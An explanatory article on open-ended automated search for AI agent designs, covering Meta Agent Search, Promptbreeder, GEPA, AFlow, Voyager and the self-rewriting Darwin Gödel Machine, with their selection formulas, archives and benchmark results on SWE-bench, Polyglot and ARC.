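# Open-ended search for AI agent designs

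## What does it mean to search for an agent design?

An AI agent is a foundation model, such as a large language model, together with the software that lets it plan, use tools and work on a task over many steps. People usually write that software by hand, but in recent years researchers have also used foundation models to write it. A program prompts a model to write a new agent, tests the agent on a set of tasks, and stores it with its score. The program then prompts the model for another agent, giving it the stored agents to build on. The model's weights normally stay fixed, and only the software changes. Researchers call such a search open-ended when it keeps producing new and varied designs and may build on any of them, including those that scored badly.

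Research on searching for agent designs draws on older fields. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, relates this research to AutoML (the automatic design of machine-learning systems), meta-learning and program search. The research also owes much to evolutionary computation, which supplied the idea of an archive, and to a 2003 theoretical proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps.

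### One small agent, part by part

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), a study of coding agents that rewrite their own code, starts with a small agent built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The prompt contains the location of a code repository, the problem to solve and instructions for running the repository's tests. The model can use a bash tool to run shell commands and an editor to view, create or overwrite files. At each step, the model picks a tool, and the surrounding program runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model stops.

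Everything in that description except the model is scaffold (many engineers now say "harness"). In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. They divide Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The small coding agent has one prompt, two tools and no memory beyond the current conversation. Its control logic is a plain loop that makes a single attempt and submits the result. A descendant of this agent had a stricter loop. If the finished patch was empty or changed only test files, the program reset the repository and started again, up to three attempts in total.

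The file editor shows how much one part of an agent can matter. In the starting agent, the model has to reproduce an entire file to change one line, and may damage unrelated code. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents from the same run that tried to fix this. One kept the old command and added edits by line number and by text fragment, plus a safety check that refuses an edit if it alters the first or last three lines of a file too much. The other replaced the old command with a string replacement tool. The model supplies the exact text to remove and the text to insert, and the tool acts only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Using the same model, the starting agent solved 20.0% of its test tasks, the agent with line-number editing solved 23.3%, and the agent with string replacement solved 40.5%.

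The editor alone does not explain the whole gap, because the string-replacement agent had also inherited from its parent the ability to view a chosen range of lines. The two percentages also seem to come from different samples, since 23.3% fits 14 of 60 tasks and 40.5% fits 81 of 200. But both agents used the same model weights, so any difference beyond chance came from the scaffold.

### What a search can reach

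*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) treats agent design as an optimisation problem with three components. The search space is the set of agents that a method can represent. The search algorithm determines how the method moves through that space, including how it divides its effort between refining good designs and trying unfamiliar ones. The evaluation function turns an agent's behaviour into a score. This is most often accuracy on a set of validation tasks, but Hu and colleagues note that it could also include cost, speed or safety.

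The narrowest search space in common use contains only prompts. PromptBreeder, one of the earlier methods, rewrites only an agent's instructions. For the small coding agent, this kind of search might find that the model does better when told to reproduce a bug before fixing it, but it couldn't find the string-replacement editor or the second attempt, because rewording a prompt can't add a tool or a loop.

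Other methods search over graphs, in which each node is an operation such as a model call and each connection passes the output of one node to another. A graph search could send a draft patch to a separate model call for review, or run several attempts in parallel and pass them to a judge. But it can only use the kinds of node and connection that its designer provided, so it can't create a new editing tool, or a loop with an unforeseen stopping rule, unless those kinds allow it. Hu and colleagues also argue that foundation models have learned a great deal about ordinary programming languages, and that this knowledge is much less useful in a graph notation invented for one project.

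They therefore search over code. Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, so a space of Python programs contains every possible scaffold, including any combination of prompts, tools and workflows. People can also read the results, and a search can start from existing open-source agent libraries. However, a search will visit only a tiny part of the space. Hu and colleagues narrowed the search further for efficiency. In their method, Meta Agent Search, the model that writes the agents receives a framework of under 100 lines and fills in a single function. The space also has a limit: if the model the agents run on is frozen, none of them will have an ability that no prompt, tool or workflow can draw out of its weights.

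Retraining changes θ and leaves Σ fixed. Ren and colleagues describe it as slower and more expensive than changing the scaffold, with stable effects across many tasks, and describe scaffold changes as quick and easy to undo. An agent that edits code could in principle also edit the script that trains its own model. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for later because of the computing it would require.

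Searching for agents also differs from searching for algorithms, although the methods look similar. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them, and good programs feed into later proposals. The resulting program is the answer, for instance a procedure that constructs a mathematical object, and it can usually run without a language model after the search. An agent's code keeps calling a language model while it works, so its score depends on both the model and the code, and the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

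### Proof or measurement

An evaluation function does not have to involve test tasks. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only when a mathematical proof justifies the change. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher. Its code also includes axioms, which are formal statements that the proof searcher may take as given. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, which events bring rewards or penalties, what is known about the environment, and the machine's own initial program.

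The machine's goal is to maximise expected future reward:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present moment t, T is the end of the machine's life, and the expectation is over the remaining uncertainty about the environment. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that carrying out the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once it has a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

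The comparison with leaving the code alone is strict because the utility of waiting includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof that the rewrite beats waiting therefore also proves that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every such rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources, so the machine cannot get stuck on a merely decent design.

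He also noted that the machine has to pass over helpful rewrites whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited time and memory, the machine will pass over many more helpful rewrites.

For an agent built on a foundation model, the first difficulty is writing the axioms. The theorem would have to establish that a new prompt or tool makes the model solve more software problems in future. Nobody has a formal description of those problems, or a way to derive the model's behaviour on them without running it, even though one could in principle write down every multiplication it performs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests. A tool tuned to one setup may confuse an agent in another, and the effect depends on the model's training.

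The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the self-rewriting but replaces the proof with a trial, in which it runs the modified agent on a benchmark and checks the score. This makes the idea workable but gives up the guarantee. A good score is evidence only about the tasks in the benchmark, and a search that follows scores can get stuck.

### The two benchmarks

Much of this work takes those scores from two coding benchmarks. Each task in SWE-bench consists of a real open-source Python project, such as the web framework Django, and a GitHub issue that reports a bug or asks for a change. The agent edits the project's files, often more than one. The benchmark then applies the agent's patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. The agent gets credit if the tests show that the patch resolves the issue, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that human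 reviewers filtered to remove unsolvable tasks. Zhang and colleagues treated all of its tasks as solvable, but OpenAI, which published the subset, disputed this after an audit in February 2026.

Polyglot consists of programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The agent mostly writes one file from scratch, though it has to read others to see what the exercise requires. Hidden tests again determine success. The public leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again (pass@2). Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt (pass@1), so their figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's. They chose Polyglot partly because foundation models have probably seen less of it in training than of SWE-bench.

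Scores on both benchmarks are noisy because the models' outputs vary and because full evaluations are so expensive that researchers often use a sample of tasks. If an agent would solve 30% of tasks in the long run, its score on a random sample of 60 has a standard error of about six percentage points. The highest-scoring agent in an archive may therefore owe part of its lead to luck, which is one reason not to build on that agent alone.

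### Stepping stones and archives

The larger reason would hold even if every score were exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small coding agent solves 20 tasks out of 100 and that the search always extends the best design so far. One child has a longer prompt and solves 24. Another writes its own tests before it edits anything, but loses track of the task in pages of test output and solves 17. The search drops the test-writer and refines the prompt until the score levels off at 26. Had it kept the test-writer, one further change, a tool that cuts the test output down to the failing lines, would have raised the score to 40. Adding test-writing to the refined agent later would not help, because that step would lower the score and the search would reject it again.

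The test-writer in this example is a stepping stone, a design that may do poorly itself but can lead to a better one. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive when following the objective is unlikely to lead a search to the goal in reasonable time. They illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only after you push them together. They argue that deception tends to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because nobody can say beforehand what the intermediate steps look like.

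Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from those already tried. There are only so many simple ways to behave, so a search that has used them up must move on to more complex ones. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze, running the experiment from scratch 40 times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*. Novelty search reached the exit in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded progress towards it. In a second task, two-legged walkers travelled further when their controllers had evolved for novelty than when they had evolved for distance.

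Both tasks have a fairly compact range of behaviours, and Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search does not solve every problem. Mouret and Clune (2015) point out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search works badly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. Agent code is an extreme case, since a program can differ from earlier ones in endless ways and still be useless.

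Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the score and adds variety to it. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest. For robots these might be speed, with height and weight as the features. The features define a grid, and each cell of the grid holds the best design found so far with that combination, so the fastest tall, light robot occupies one cell and the fastest short, heavy robot another. The algorithm fills some cells with random designs and then repeats a short cycle:

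1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a modified copy of its design.
2. Measure the copy's performance and features.
3. Put the copy into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse design. Otherwise discard the copy.

The stored designs make up the archive. A slow robot stays in it as long as it is the fastest of its kind, and its descendants may land in a very different cell and become the best design there. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) call this family of algorithms "quality diversity" in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Mouret and Clune also reported that MAP-Elites tends to find a better top design than methods that search only for the top design, though they presented their 2015 text as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all its experiments.

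Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive but not the grid. Robots can be compared by height and weight, but it is hard to say in advance which two or three measurable features distinguish one scaffold from another. Meta Agent Search stores the agents it generates along with their scores, and the Darwin Gödel Machine stores every agent that can still edit code. Hu and colleagues interpret one run on logic puzzles as an example of stepping stones. Three ideas about giving feedback on draft answers appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12 without high scores at the time, and the run's best agent later combined them. This single run does not show that a search without those detours would have failed.

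Without a grid, something else has to determine which new designs are worth having. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a general definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

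- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing is left to discover. If the television instead keeps jumping between unrelated channels, it fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. An agent search that produced one bizarre program after another would fail on learnability for the same reason.

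The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated 3D tasks, whose novelty levelled off after about a month of training. Searches over agent designs have been short. Hu and colleagues' puzzle experiment ran for 25 iterations, and Zhang and colleagues' runs lasted 80. Such runs could show open-endedness over at most that many steps. Researchers who call these searches open-ended mainly mean that the procedure keeps old designs available and encourages unfamiliar ones.

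The encouragement comes largely from the foundation model. Hughes and colleagues argue that models trained on large amounts of human data have learned what people find interesting and can use this to steer a search. Hu and colleagues rely on this ability. They show the model the archive, ask it for an agent that is new in an interesting way, and have it check its proposal twice for novelty before any test.

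## How does a fixed meta agent invent new agents, prompts and tools?

Meta Agent Search, the 2024 method of Hu and colleagues, uses one model as the meta agent, which writes new agents, and another that runs inside those agents and attempts the tasks. In the experiments, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran inside them. Neither model changes during a search. The meta agent's instructions also stay the same, except for the archive pasted into them, so the search accumulates knowledge only by adding to that archive.

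### The loop

The archive can start empty, but in the main experiments Hu and colleagues filled it with published designs. For logic puzzles there were five:

- Chain-of-thought tells the model to reason step by step before it answers.
- Self-consistency samples several such answers and combines them.
- Self-Refine makes the model criticise its own answer and try again, up to five times.
- LLM Debate gives several copies of the model different roles and lets them argue for two rounds.
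- A simplified version of a method called Intelligent Go-Explore collects deliberately different answers and combines them.

In each iteration the meta agent receives a description of the tasks, the framework code, a list of common coding mistakes and the archive of designs with their scores. Its instructions are to raise the score by proposing "interestingly new agents". The meta agent chooses what to borrow from the archived designs, since no rule selects a parent.

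The meta agent's reply contains its reasoning, a name for the new agent and the code of one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. The function can call the model any number of times, give each call a different role, and pass the output of one call to another. Written this way, Self-Refine is a loop with one call that criticises the answer and another that tries again.

The meta agent then reviews its proposal twice. Hu and colleagues describe both rounds as novelty checks, but in their published prompts only the first round covers novelty. In that round, the model is told to compare the design with the archive, replace the design if it is not interesting, and look for mistakes and improvements. The second round only corrects the code. If the program still crashes during evaluation, the meta agent gets the error message and up to five chances to repair it, but a low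 score does not trigger a repair.

```
archive = known designs with their scores
repeat N times:
    agent = meta_agent(task description, framework, archive)
    agent = meta_agent(agent, "is it new? any mistakes?")
    agent = meta_agent(agent, "correct the code")
    score = evaluate(agent, validation tasks)
    while evaluate crashes, at most 5 times:
        agent = meta_agent(agent, error message)
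        score = evaluate(agent, validation tasks)
    add agent and score to archive
```

The meta agent learns almost nothing about how a design behaved except its score. If an agent fails half its tasks, the archive doesn't record which ones or why. Hu and colleagues called this a weakness and suggested letting the meta agent study the running logs.

### One run on ARC puzzles

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, shows a few coloured input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues took 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing from the easy public set, all with grids of at most 5×5 cells. Agents had to write the rule as a program. The framework gave them one tool that ran a program on the worked examples and another that applied it to the test grid. Each agent attempted every puzzle five times.

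In iteration 3 of 25, the meta agent wrote a design that generates several chain-of-thought answers, refines them and combines the best. Most later designs built on this pattern. The three feedback ideas that served as stepping stones were comments from several different angles (iteration 5), experts that judge a single trait such as efficiency or simplicity (iteration 11) and a call that imitates a human reviewer (iteration 12). In the best agent they work as follows:

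1. Five model calls each write a program. The agent discards any program that fails on all the worked examples.
2. One call comments on each surviving program as a human reviewer might.
3. Three "experts" comment on its efficiency, readability and simplicity.
4. Another call revises the program in the light of the comments, three times over.
5. The agent ranks the programs by the number of worked examples they solve, and a final call writes an answer based on the top three.

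That adds up to as many as 41 model calls for one puzzle, compared with one for plain chain-of-thought. One step in the code the meta agent wrote also seems not to work as intended. To remove repetition from the comments, the published code splits them into single words and puts the words in a Python set, which drops duplicates but does not preserve word order. The revising call therefore receives a jumble of words. The agent still ranked first, and a search that uses only scores is unlikely to detect a fault like this.

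On the test puzzles this agent scored 13.7%, against 8.0% for self-consistency, the best of the hand-written designs. That is about 41 successes against 24, each in 300 attempts, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The 13.7% is probably a little too high, because Hu and colleagues scored every agent in the run on the test puzzles and picked the top three by those scores. Luck therefore helped decide which agents they reported. Both models have long been superseded, so the absolute figures are now useful only as a record of 2024.

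### Larger gains in reading and mathematics

Hu and colleagues also ran a separate 30-iteration search on each of four question-answering benchmarks, adding two more hand-written designs to the seeds. They compared the results with OPRO, which improves only the prompt, and repeated the searches with an empty archive. All scores are out of 100. The DROP score is F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and the reference answer, and the other scores are accuracy.

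| Benchmark | Best hand-written agent | Prompt search (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search | Same, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains over the best hand-written agents were 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM. On MMLU and GPQA they were under four points, about the margin of error. Extra calls to the model can correct arithmetic errors but can't supply missing facts, and Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the harder questions.

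On MGSM, the search surprisingly did better without any seeds, reaching 67.5%, about 14 points higher than with them. Hu and colleagues suspect that the known designs narrowed the meta agent's ideas. This would be a problem for a method that relies on showing the model earlier work, although the seeds helped on the other three benchmarks. We can't tell from the margins of error whether removing the seeds caused the gain, because they come from resampling test results and don't measure how much two identical searches would differ.

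The agents kept some of their advantage on other tasks and models. Later researchers have questioned how well meta agents use their archives and whether the gains are worth the cost.

### Prompts that rewrite prompts

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), which came a year before Meta Agent Search, searched over prompts alone. It evolved both the prompts and the instructions for changing them, whereas Meta Agent Search keeps its instructions for making changes fixed.

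Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units. A unit normally holds two task prompts, which the model receives one after the other when it solves a problem, and one mutation prompt, which tells a model how to rewrite a task prompt. An early mutation prompt might be as plain as "Make a variant of the prompt." The program draws two units at random and compares their scores on batches of 100 training questions. It then overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Two of the possible mutations are:

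P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

Here P is a task prompt, M is a mutation prompt, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. In the first line, the model follows M to rewrite P. In the second, it rewrites M by following a fixed instruction H, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The program immediately applies the new M′ to the unit's task prompt, so the resulting prompt's score also reflects the quality of M′. In one of the nine kinds of mutation, the model sees a correct worked solution and guesses the instruction that led to it.

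With Google's PaLM 2-L model, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OPRO scored 80.2%. OPRO's best prompt was an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, while Promptbreeder's was essentially the single word "SOLUTION", which few people would have thought to try.

This comparison alone does not show that evolving the mutation prompts helps, because the two methods differ in many other ways. Fernando and colleagues therefore ran ablations on the mathematics datasets and on a hate-speech task. Removing any of the self-referential parts lowered the score in nearly every case. Rewriting the problem description when the program creates its first prompts helped the most, and evolving the mutation prompts helped less.

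### Learning from written feedback

Promptbreeder selects prompts by score, much as Meta Agent Search leaves its meta agent to work from scores. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, also gave the model an account of what went wrong. GEPA works on systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt, and changes only the prompts. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The program picks a candidate, meaning a full set of prompts for the system, and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
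2. It records the reasoning, the tool calls and any text that the evaluation produced, such as a compiler error.
3. A model receives this record together with one of the prompts, works out what that prompt contributed to the successes and failures, and writes a new version.
4. If the new version does better on the same batch, the program adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set.

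One of the systems answers questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from two documents. The prompt for its second search began as a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, including instructions to search for what the first document left out and not to rephrase the question. The system's score with GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 38 to 69 after GEPA rewrote all its prompts.

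GEPA's rule for picking candidates can replace the MAP-Elites grid, which is hard to define for scaffolds. The rule treats each validation task as a cell. GEPA finds the best score on each task and keeps every candidate that achieves it on at least one. It then drops any candidate if another scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. The remaining candidates are called a Pareto front.

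Suppose candidate A solves eight of ten tasks, B solves four, including the two that A fails, and C solves five that A also solves. GEPA drops C, even though it solves more tasks than B, because A solves every task that C does. It keeps B, which may contain advice that A lacks. GEPA then chooses a parent in proportion to the number of tasks on which each candidate has the best score, counting ties, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

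Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of the method the same. The average gain over the original prompts was 12.4 points with the Pareto rule, 6.1 when the program always built on the best candidate, and 5.1 when it kept the best four. This is direct evidence that building on specialists with middling total scores can help, at least when only the prompts change.

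Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score by 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model's weights. GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per benchmark on average, while GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better on one benchmark, the AIME 2025 competition problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. GEPA's advantage is therefore clearest when running many trials is impractical and the model can already do most of the task when given clear instructions.

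An optional step called Merge combines prompts from two lineages, taking the better version of each prompt. It raised the average score slightly with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues think the program may have merged lineages before they had diverged enough.

### A tree of workflows

Workflows, which are set sequences of model calls, fall between prompts and unrestricted code. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for them with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Its search tree has complete workflows in place of game positions, and changes that turn one workflow into another in place of moves.

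AFlow writes workflows as code, as Meta Agent Search does, but it fixes the model, its temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the output format. The search can alter the prompts and the code that connects the model calls. AFlow also gives the search ready-made building blocks, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues call operators. One drafts an answer, one reviews and revises it, one combines several answers and one runs tests. A general-purpose operator covers anything else.

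To choose a workflow to modify, AFlow considers the top scorers and the blank starting template, and picks workflow i with probability

P(i) = λ · 1/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of workflows under consideration, sᵢ is the score of workflow i and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every workflow the same chance, and the second favours high scores. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4. If scores are in percentage points, a workflow five points behind the leader gets about a seventh of the leader's weight in the second term. The blank template always stays in the running, so the search can start afresh at any round.

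A model then proposes a change to the chosen workflow. It receives the workflow, a list of earlier changes to it and their effects, and logs of the workflow's answers alongside the correct ones. The program runs the new workflow several times on validation problems, records whether the change helped, and repeats the cycle. It selects those problems in advance by running the blank template five times and keeping the ones on which the score varied most, because problems that every workflow solves, or that none solves, would not help to compare workflows.

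Zhang, Xiang and colleagues report that AFlow beat hand-designed methods by 5.7% on average over six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and question answering, and earlier automated methods by 19.5%. They attribute Meta Agent Search's weaker results to its archive, a plain list that grows until the model can no longer extract useful guidance from it. This explanation is plausible, but AFlow also has operators and detailed logs, so its overall lead does not show how much the tree contributed. The operators also encode human knowledge that the search did not have to discover. *A²Flow* (2025), which builds on AFlow, uses what it calls self-adaptive operators instead.

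### Tools that an agent writes for itself

In Meta Agent Search, any helper function the meta agent invents sits inside one agent's `forward` function, so a later agent has it only if the meta agent copies the code. A shared library of tools lets later agents reuse such functions. Ren and colleagues distinguish creating new tools from the more modest improvements of choosing better among existing tools and refining them.

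An early example is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft using GPT-4. The model proposes a task for itself, such as making a stone pickaxe, and writes a JavaScript function to carry it out. Voyager runs the function and returns any errors and the state of the game to the model, which revises its code. A separate model call judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, Voyager stores the function in a skill library with a short description.

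Voyager searches the library by meaning. It converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. For each new task, it finds the stored functions whose descriptions fit best and puts their code in the prompt. The model can then call those functions in the new one it writes, so a function for making an iron pickaxe can use an older one for smelting ore. When Wang, Xie and colleagues removed the library, the agent's progress tended to level off in the later stages of the game.

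Voyager's library stores individual functions, whereas a search such as Meta Agent Search keeps an archive of whole agents. The library grows while a single agent works, without rival agents or a benchmark to choose between them. Adding a function takes little compute because it doesn't require evaluating a whole agent. But the check at the end of each task has to be right, because later functions may build on any faulty function it passes.

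More recently, *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also applies search to such libraries, optimising a package of skills with one level of search for its structure and another for its content.

### What people still decide

In all these methods, people set most of the rules for creating new designs. Hu and colleagues wrote the meta agent's prompts, chose its model and had it reflect twice. In GEPA and AFlow, people wrote the instructions for revising a prompt or workflow and the formulas for choosing what to revise. Voyager can add functions without limit but cannot change the procedure that checks and stores them.

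Promptbreeder goes furthest because it evolves its mutation prompts, but the instruction H that rewrites them stays the same, as do the nine kinds of mutation and the tournament. Fernando and colleagues also point out that the model always receives the task prompts in the same order, so the search can change only their content.

Because the meta agent is fixed, discovering better agents does not improve the meta agent itself. If Meta Agent Search found an agent that was excellent at writing code, the same meta agent would still write the next proposal, following the same instructions. It could read the better agent's code in the archive but could not use the agent itself. Hu and colleagues observed that the meta agent is also an agent, so a search could in principle redesign it too, but they left that for future work.

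## How does the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own code?

Zhang and colleagues released the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It starts with an archive that holds one small coding agent. Every agent in the archive attempts programming tasks from a benchmark. If the outer loop picks an agent as a parent, that agent also edits a copy of its own repository to produce a child, so the system has no separate meta agent, unlike Meta Agent Search.

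### One agent in both roles

Zhang and colleagues write self-modification in pseudocode as c = p.modify(p), where the parent agent p modifies its own code to produce the child agent c. If a fixed meta agent made the changes instead, the line would be c = g₀.modify(p), where g₀ is the starting agent.

The agent uses the same code to solve problems in other repositories and to modify itself. Its main function takes a repository and a problem description, and the repository can be Django's or the agent's own. A change to that function or to the tools therefore also affects later self-modification. For example, once a lineage has the string-replacement editor, its members can use it on their own source files.

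The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark score in place of Schmidhuber's proof. It keeps any child that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and uses the score to determine how often that child becomes a parent itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can keep getting better at modifying itself only if higher scores on coding benchmarks reflect better coding ability, and better coding ability leads to better self-modification. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. It is supported by the fact that self-modification is a coding task, in which the agent receives a repository and a written request for a change, much as it does in SWE-bench. Some earlier self-improving systems lacked this overlap between benchmark and self-modification. An agent could get better at school mathematics, for example, without getting better at editing Python. *A Self-Improving Coding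 Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) points out that Gödel Agent was tested on language and mathematics benchmarks, and that STOP improved itself on algorithmic problems.

Solving coding tasks and improving an agent still overlap only partly. Hidden tests settle whether a SWE-bench patch works, but the only way to test whether a new feature makes an agent better is to run the agent on many more tasks. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) rewrote the agents, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises. The Polyglot score therefore measured how well a scaffold worked with o3-mini, which is only indirect evidence of how well it would help Claude rewrite the next agent. A successor, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, guides its search with a separate estimate called CMP.

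### One iteration

Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The outer loop samples a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a problem to solve and implements it in a copy of its own repository. The modified copy is the child.
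4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more.
5. If the child solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the outer loop discards it.

These are the stages for SWE-bench. On Polyglot, an agent needs to solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach the larger set, and there is no third stage.

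Zhang and colleagues chose o1 for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models they had. Its prompt contains the parent's code, the log, the original GitHub issue, the parent's failed patch, the test results and the benchmark's private tests, which the agent doesn't see while working on the task. The model summarises what the agent tried, lists possible improvements, chooses one, suggests how to implement it and writes it up in the style of a GitHub issue. Only the implementation suggestion and the write-up go to the parent.

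The prompt calls for an improvement that would be useful in any repository, and it includes practical advice. One piece of advice is that the agent will usually find and use common tools by itself but may need explicit instructions for more specialised ones. The prompt also forbids `while True` loops because they can leave an agent stuck. People worked out these rules beforehand, so the search did not have to discover them.

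The proposals vary in how much they leave the parent to work out. The one that led to the string-replacement editor was close to a specification and even included the rule that the old text must occur exactly once. The one that led to the line-number editor was looser. It described "line or token-based editing" with safeguards for the surrounding code and left the details to the parent. (Judging by the code that followed, the paper appears to print these two proposals under each other's headings.) In both cases, the parent also wrote tests for the new commands.

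Many attempts broke the agent, and only 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. The staged tests avoid spending money on the broken agents and reserve the most reliable measurement for agents that look strong. They also determine which projects the score covers. The first 10 tasks all come from Django, the next 50 from Django and the documentation generator Sphinx, and the last 140 from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. About three-quarters of the 200 tasks come from Django.

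### Choosing a parent

The outer loop gives each agent a weight w:

w = s · h

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score as a fraction, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The rule leaves out any agent with a perfect score, since it would have no failures to learn from.

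The factor s increases with an agent's performance, rising steeply as scores approach 0.5. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks gets more than ten times the s of one that solves 20%. The factor h is higher for agents that the search has built on less. It falls to a half after one working child and to a third after two.

Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Score α | Working children n | s | h | Weight | Probability |
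|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 0.10 |

The agent with a score of 0.3 is the most likely parent, although its score is well below the leader's. If it then produces a working child, its weight halves to 0.060, which is less than the leader's. The leader's weight also falls with each working child it produces. With ten, its weight would be 0.045, slightly less than that of a childless agent with a score of 0.2. Every agent without a perfect score keeps a nonzero probability of being selected, so the search can return to any of them.

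Because only working children add to n, a parent that keeps producing broken children retains its full bonus. The loop may therefore repeatedly select an agent that solves benchmark tasks fairly well but is bad at modifying itself.

### From 20% to 50%

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks to complete 80 iterations, running two at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) both rewrote the agents and attempted the tasks. The starting agent solved 20.0% of its tasks, and the best agent in the final archive solved 50.0%.

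In April 2025, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced was OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same Claude model. The search started with a very simple agent and came close to what human developers had achieved with that model, though it had also used those tasks to choose its best agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source agents still scored higher.

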